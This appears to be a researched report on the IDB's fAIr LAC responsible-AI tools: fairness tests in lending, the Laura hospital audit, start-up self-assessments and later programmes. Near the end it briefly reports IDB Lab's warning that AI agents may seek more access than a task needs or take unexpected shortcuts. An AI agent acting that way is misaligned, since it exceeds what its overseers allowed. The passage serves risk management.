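The comparison doesn't hold the number of loans constant. The lender makes 3,453 loans under the single cut-off and about 5,400 under demographic parity, so some of the improvement for orange applicants comes from looser lending, which also helps blue applicants. A ministry with a fixed budget would need to compare the rules at the same number of awards, where a gain for one group means a loss for the other.

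The simulation also shows whether rejected applicants would have repaid, which a real lender doesn't know. Even complete records may be unfair, and González and colleagues warn that their method does not solve the problem if someone assigned the outcomes unjustly. Suppose a bank lets blue customers pay a month late before it records a default, but allows orange customers only a week. The data would then contain too few reliable orange borrowers, and the bank could fully satisfy equal opportunity while ignoring the people it had misclassified.

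González and colleagues do not prescribe a single fairness criterion, but they call equal opportunity acceptable in many cases. This is reasonable for loans or scholarships when there is a good record of merit. An official who wants to correct past exclusion may still have good reason to prefer demographic parity.

### Monitoring, explanation and traceability

A model that passes these tests can still get worse in use, for example when a ministry digitises its records in a way that changes what a variable means. Specialists call such changes drift. González and colleagues recommend that teams compare incoming data with the training data and track errors separately for each protected group, since a stable average can hide a decline for a minority. Where possible, the institution should also handle some randomly chosen cases the old way to find out whether the system improves results.

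Feedback can also cause problems. A system that decides which job advertisements people see, for example, learns only from their responses to those advertisements. The toolkit mentions this danger but covers only systems that are not interactive, so it leaves out reinforcement learning, in which software learns from the consequences of its own actions.

People affected by a prediction may have a legal or moral right to know the reasons for it. When the stakes are high, the toolkit favours models that people can follow, such as a small decision tree, and variables plausibly connected to the outcome. For more complex models, it suggests Shapley values, which show how much each variable contributes to the difference between one person's prediction and the average prediction. In its example, a model gives one person a 0.83 probability of heart disease, against an average of 0.34, and tobacco,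 age and cholesterol account for much of the difference.

Such an explanation describes how the model calculates its prediction and doesn't establish what causes the disease. Some patients in the heart data had already received treatment to lower their blood pressure, so a low reading could belong to someone at high risk. González and colleagues warn that it would be wrong and potentially dangerous to conclude that lowering blood pressure promotes heart disease. Likewise, a counsellor in the dropout project could tell a mother that absences put her son on the list, but could not infer from the model alone that better attendance would keep him in school.

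The final check is traceability. The team should document its data sources, code, software versions, monitoring plan and use of the results well enough for an outsider to repeat the work with little or no help. The IDB's *Responsible AI Toolkit* applies this advice to its own workbook by linking to a public repository with the workbook's material, including a file that describes the software needed to run it.

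Published code also lets readers find mistakes. In the medicine example, González and colleagues set aside some weeks for testing, but their printed code trains the model on all the weeks, including those. This is the leakage between training and test data that they tell the toolkit's readers to avoid. Because the model is so simple, the mistake probably changes the 4% error very little, and the lesson about sales and demand still holds.

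## Who took up the tools, and what became of them after 2021?

Anyone can download fAIr LAC's tools, and universities, government agencies and start-up programmes have taught them or produced related ones. Figures on how many teams used fAIr LAC's tools are scarce, and no published evaluation appears to have examined whether users changed their systems as a result.

The OECD, which co-produced the data-science toolkit, presents it on its website. The IDB still offers version 1.0.0, with its code, in a collection of open-source tools. The bank invites institutions to write in when they have reused a tool, but the toolkit's page lists no examples. Officials can easily find the toolkit, but this doesn't show that any of them have tested a model with it.

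*Uso estratégico y responsable de la inteligencia artificial en el sector público* (2022), an outside review that the OECD wrote with the development bank CAF, surveys the AI strategies, projects and skills of governments in the region. An OECD committee approved it in January 2022, less than four months after the project manual came out, so it could not have measured the manual's effects.

### The Chilean guide

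Chile's Digital Government Division has its own guide for officials planning decision-support or decision-making systems, with examples that fit Chilean law. The division wrote it with researchers from Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez and support from IDB Lab, according to the OECD's catalogue entry, *Guía Formulación ética de proyectos de ciencia de datos*. The database entry from Colombia's Universidad de los Andes, *Ethical Formulation Guide for Data Science Projects*, dates the guide to August 2022 and lists it as in force but not mandatory. The guide covers every stage from planning to accountability, but not the retirement of a system.

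The Chilean guide and the project manual probably developed in parallel, with ideas passing between them through María Paz Hermosilla's team. They cover much the same subject, and Hermosilla, the first author named on the manual, also led the Chilean project behind the guide. Índice Latam's *Ethical Algorithms* recounts that this project began in 2020, after she approached IDB Lab for money, so it was under way before the manual appeared in September 2021. None of these sources describes either text as a version of the other.

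The OECD's catalogue lists no use cases for the Chilean guide, and the OECD warns that it does not vet or endorse the tools in the catalogue. The same project also led ChileCompra, the state purchasing agency, to write standard terms for buying data-science and AI services, which the Comptroller General approved. The terms include requirements on transparency, fairness and data protection. Suppliers must accept them to win a contract that includes them, whereas the guide is voluntary.

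The project also worked with Chile's Council for Transparency on rules for disclosing how public bodies use algorithms. The two surveyed more than 800 public organisations and tested a draft of the rules on seven algorithms in four of them. The final rules came out in 2023. A second phase began that July with Chilean public research money and without the IDB's formal involvement, so the work continued after the bank's funding ended. fAIr LAC helped to start the Chilean project, but the credit for this work belongs to the project itself, and the work is at most indirect evidence that anyone used the fAIr LAC manuals.

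### Start-ups and pilots

The bank was one of the first users of its own method. In 2020 IDB Lab added ethical assessments, under the fAIr LAC name, to its review of projects seeking money to fight COVID-19. IDB Lab judged each project on its technology, whether it complied with data-protection and sector laws, whether it could operate where it was needed, and whether it made sense as a contribution to public health.

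fAIr LAC later brought the self-assessment for entrepreneurs into training programmes that other organisations ran. It worked with Cubo Academy in Brazil, with the accelerator Magical and the school of government at Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez in Chile, and with a programme called PASIA at the Tecnológico de Monterrey in Mexico. It also contributed to a diploma in law and AI at a second Chilean university and to Google for Startups' accelerator for Latin America. Founders could have ten hours of sessions with specialists in data science, investment, law and other fields. They completed the self-assessment at the end.

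This is evidence of use, but fAIr LAC doesn't say how many start-ups took part, how many finished or what they changed. The timing also limits what the exercise could achieve, because by the end of an accelerator a company usually has a product and perhaps customers, and it is late to discover that the product was built on the wrong data.

fAIr LAC issues a digital credential to individual participants from the start-up and records it on a blockchain to prevent forgery. According to fAIr LAC, the credential confirms that the company went through an ethical review but does "not in any way certify" that its product is ethical.

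The public-service pilots that fAIr LAC lists include a schools project in Uruguay and a document verification system at Colombia's Department for Social Prosperity. In Uruguay, 13.4% of children repeated the first grade, and 29% of sixth graders were older than normal for their grade. Early Warning System's *Design and Execution of Pilot Projects under fAIr LAC Initiative* records a modest grant of US$150,000 for such work. The pilots show that public agencies were willing to work with fAIr LAC, but they don't show which of its tools the agencies used.

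IDB staff later drew lessons from the pilots. In *Responsible Artificial Intelligence for Growth in Latin America and the Caribbean*, Carrasco, Narita and colleagues advise securing the commitment of an organisation's leaders and technical staff, because a pilot is then more likely to go ahead and be monitored. They also recommend building ethical checks into the software and forms that teams already use to manage projects. Both lessons suggest that a manual alone had not been enough.

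### What the audit of Laura found

The most detailed evidence is about Laura, a decision-support system that warns hospital staff in Brazil when a patient is likely to deteriorate. The consultancy Eticas audited it for the IDB, which published the results as *Robô Laura* (2021). Interviews for the audit began in March 2021, while Cabrol still ran the Social Sector, and the report is dated that December.

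Laura had been in operation since 2016 and was connected to about 40 hospitals and clinics. It uses five successive sets of vital signs and the patient's age, sex, room, ward and length of stay to estimate the probability of death in hospital. Its developers trained the general model on 121,000 hospital stays. Earlier studies had tested how accurate Laura was and whether it saved time, but none had compared its results for different groups of patients.

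Eticas examined 2,874 hospital records and excluded the few that belonged to minors, leaving 2,867 adults. Laura classed a score above 0.069 as high risk, so a flag meant that the risk was high enough for someone to check, not that the patient would probably die. Laura flagged 818 patients and missed 23 of the 421 who died.

| Patients | Number | Deaths | Flagged as high risk | Flagged patients who died | Deaths that Laura missed |
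|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men 18–39 | 143 | 20 | 28 | 19 (67.9%) | 1 (5.0%) |
| Women 18–39 | 217 | 12 | 28 | 11 (39.3%) | 1 (8.3%) |
| Men 40–59 | 396 | 60 | 102 | 58 (56.9%) | 2 (3.3%) |
| Women 40–59 | 606 | 52 | 114 | 48 (42.1%) | 4 (7.7%) |
| Men 60 and over | 807 | 155 | 290 | 146 (50.3%) | 9 (5.8%) |
| Women 60 and over | 698 | 122 | 256 | 116 (45.3%) | 6 (4.9%) |

Eticas concluded that Laura predicts less well for women aged 18 to 39 and underestimates their risk, and advised the developers to warn hospital staff. The figures don't support so firm a conclusion. Laura missed one death among these women and one among men of the same age, so the rates of missed deaths differ only because fewer of the women died.

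Eticas also relied on the lower death rate among flagged young women. But false alarms overstate risk, so this rate cannot show that Laura underestimates it. Because fewer of the young women died, a larger share of their warnings would be false even if Laura treated both sexes alike. Among patients who survived, it flagged 8.3% of the young women and 7.3% of the young men. On the toolkit's criterion of equalised odds, which compares both kinds of error, the two groups look fairly similar, though the numbers are too small to be sure. The missed deaths among women aged 40 to 59 are a better reason for concern, but four cases against two is still very weak evidence.

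Other recommendations are better supported. Laura's scores generally overstated the risk of death, so Eticas advised recalibrating the model, especially around the cut-off. It also asked for a log of who opens patient data, a review of how long the data are kept, and a model card like the one in the toolkit. It also recommended telling staff and patients that Laura only supports decisions.

Eticas tested only for differences by sex and age, and the pandemic restricted its fieldwork. It therefore could not say whether Laura works equally well for Black and white patients, or for rich and poor ones. The company took part voluntarily. The IDB reported on its health blog that the results had shown the Laura team possible improvements, but did not say whether the team made any.

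The bank also published general advice on such checks. According to fAIr LAC, Aránguiz Villagrán's April 2022 audit guide uses structured questions to help an organisation decide whether a system needs an audit and what the audit should cover.

### From fAIr LAC in a box to fAIr LAC+

In 2022 the initiative gathered its tools into a package called "fAIr LAC in a box". By December it contained both self-assessments, the project manual, the data-science toolkit and the audit guide (fAIr LAC, 2022). Most came with instructional videos, and some with recorded testimonials. The Laura report accompanied the audit guide as an example. The package made the tools easier to find and use together but left the substance of the earlier manuals largely unchanged.

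The template for investors, fAIr Venture, was a new tool that grew out of the Chilean project. IDB Lab made it with Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez and Magical. In an Excel file, the investor chooses an answer to each question about a company's AI. According to the IDB, the file then assigns a level of risk to each answer and draws a radial chart of the results. The chart shows each risk separately, but the investor still has to check whether the company's answers are true.

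When the bank relaunched the initiative as fAIr LAC+ in November 2023, it moved further from publishing guides towards helping governments directly. It offered them training, advice on regulation, and support for pilots and sandboxes (controlled settings for trying out a technology or a rule), and planned a network of AI research centres (IDB, 2023). The bank launched fAIr LAC+ at the annual meeting of the region's digital government leaders, the officials most likely to commission the systems that the early manuals cover.

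Cabrol had by then left the Social Sector, and in November 2025 he wrote the foreword to the IDB's *fAIr Tech Radar* as chief strategy officer of IDB Lab. The study turns the 3S framework from the entrepreneurs' self-assessment into a survey, which 75 companies in nine countries answered. On a scale from 1 to 5, they averaged 3.1 for Solution, 2.9 for System and 2.5 for Society, which covers matters such as diversity, inclusion and sustainability.

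Micro and small businesses averaged 2.5 overall and large companies 3.3, but corporations, which the study treats as a separate class, scored only 2.6. The study attributes this to internal bureaucracy, which makes it hard to apply global policies in local offices. The survey shows that the framework was later used as a measuring instrument. It doesn't compare companies that had used fAIr LAC's tools with companies that hadn't, so it cannot show whether the tools helped.

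### RAI 4 Growth

The most ambitious attempt to spread the tools among companies is RAI 4 Growth (Responsible Artificial Intelligence for Growth). The bank approved it on 9 September 2024 with a total budget of US$3.2 million, according to Early Warning System's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence for Growth in Latin America and the Caribbean* (2025). That is about six times the cost of fAIr LAC's founding project. Adigital, a Spanish association of digital companies, runs the programme, which starts in Chile, Colombia, Ecuador, Mexico and Uruguay.

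In their plan for the programme, Carrasco and colleagues propose aligning the 3S self-assessment and fAIr Venture with Adigital's certificate of algorithmic transparency. A start-up could then assess its own system and later have someone else verify the result. This would address the main weakness of a self-assessment, as long as the verifiers can see the data and the model as well as the company's answers.

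The plan sets numerical targets, which the earlier tools seem to have lacked:

- 250 companies that develop AI and 1,000 micro, small and medium-sized businesses using tools to assess and reduce its risks
- 400 certifications or tests
- 100 organisations that support entrepreneurs, such as accelerators, with responsible AI in their procedures
- 350,000 women using or benefiting from products whose makers have taken steps against gender bias

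Most of these targets measure reach. A lender could count thousands of women among its customers and still underrate them. The evaluation planned for the third year is therefore more important. Adigital is to examine selected pilots and assess whether responsible-AI criteria reduced bias and discrimination against the people affected. That year could not have begun before September 2026. Adigital runs the programme it will be judging, so its findings will be more credible if it publishes the data and methods.

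### Generative AI and the 2026 revision

The tools of 2020 and 2021 suit models that predict something a team can later check, such as whether a pupil leaves school. Generative AI produces text, images, audio or video in response to instructions. In their 2023 article, Carrasco and colleagues dated the new wave of such systems to 2022 and stressed that people who don't work in technology could now use them.

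Suppose the education authority in the dropout example set up a chatbot to answer parents' questions about absence and transport grants. A good answer can take many forms, so counting false positives and false negatives would not be enough. The team would need to ask the same question in different ways and in each language that families speak, then check whether the chatbot invents rules or gives some parents worse advice. The toolkit suggests that experts and users review individual results, which would help, but it has no detailed method for this kind of test.

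The data profile would also be hard to complete. The team would have to find out who collected the training data and which people the data cover. Most companies use models trained by someone else, as Carrasco and colleagues note in the plan for RAI 4 Growth. The supplier may not disclose its data, and it may update the model after the authority has finished testing.

IDB Lab warns that software agents, which carry out tasks by operating other programs, may request more access than a task requires or find shortcuts that their developers did not expect. A team therefore has to decide which records an agent may open, which actions need a person's approval, and how to stop the agent. The toolkit leaves out interactive systems and gives little help with these decisions. The project manual remains more useful because its questions about the problem, the alternatives and responsibility for errors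 apply to any software.

In April 2026 the bank invited consulting firms to express interest in updating the 3S self-assessment. The notice, ConnectAmericas' *Update and technical improvement of the self-diagnosis tool "fAIr LAC 3S"* (2026), asks for a component that uses generative AI to write personalised recommendations from fAIr LAC's accumulated knowledge, and for company profiles that track ethical maturity. The firm would also improve the tool's security and ease of use, run a one-month pilot with real companies, and provide 12 months of technical support.

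The notice describes using generative AI in the questionnaire but does not mention new questions about companies' own generative systems. A start-up with a chatbot could therefore receive faster advice that still overlooks the risk of the chatbot inventing answers. Automatic recommendations would let the bank serve more companies than its mentors can, but they could be wrong or too general, and a founder without a specialist on the team might not notice. The bank can use the pilot to compare these recommendations with experienced mentors' advice before relying on them.
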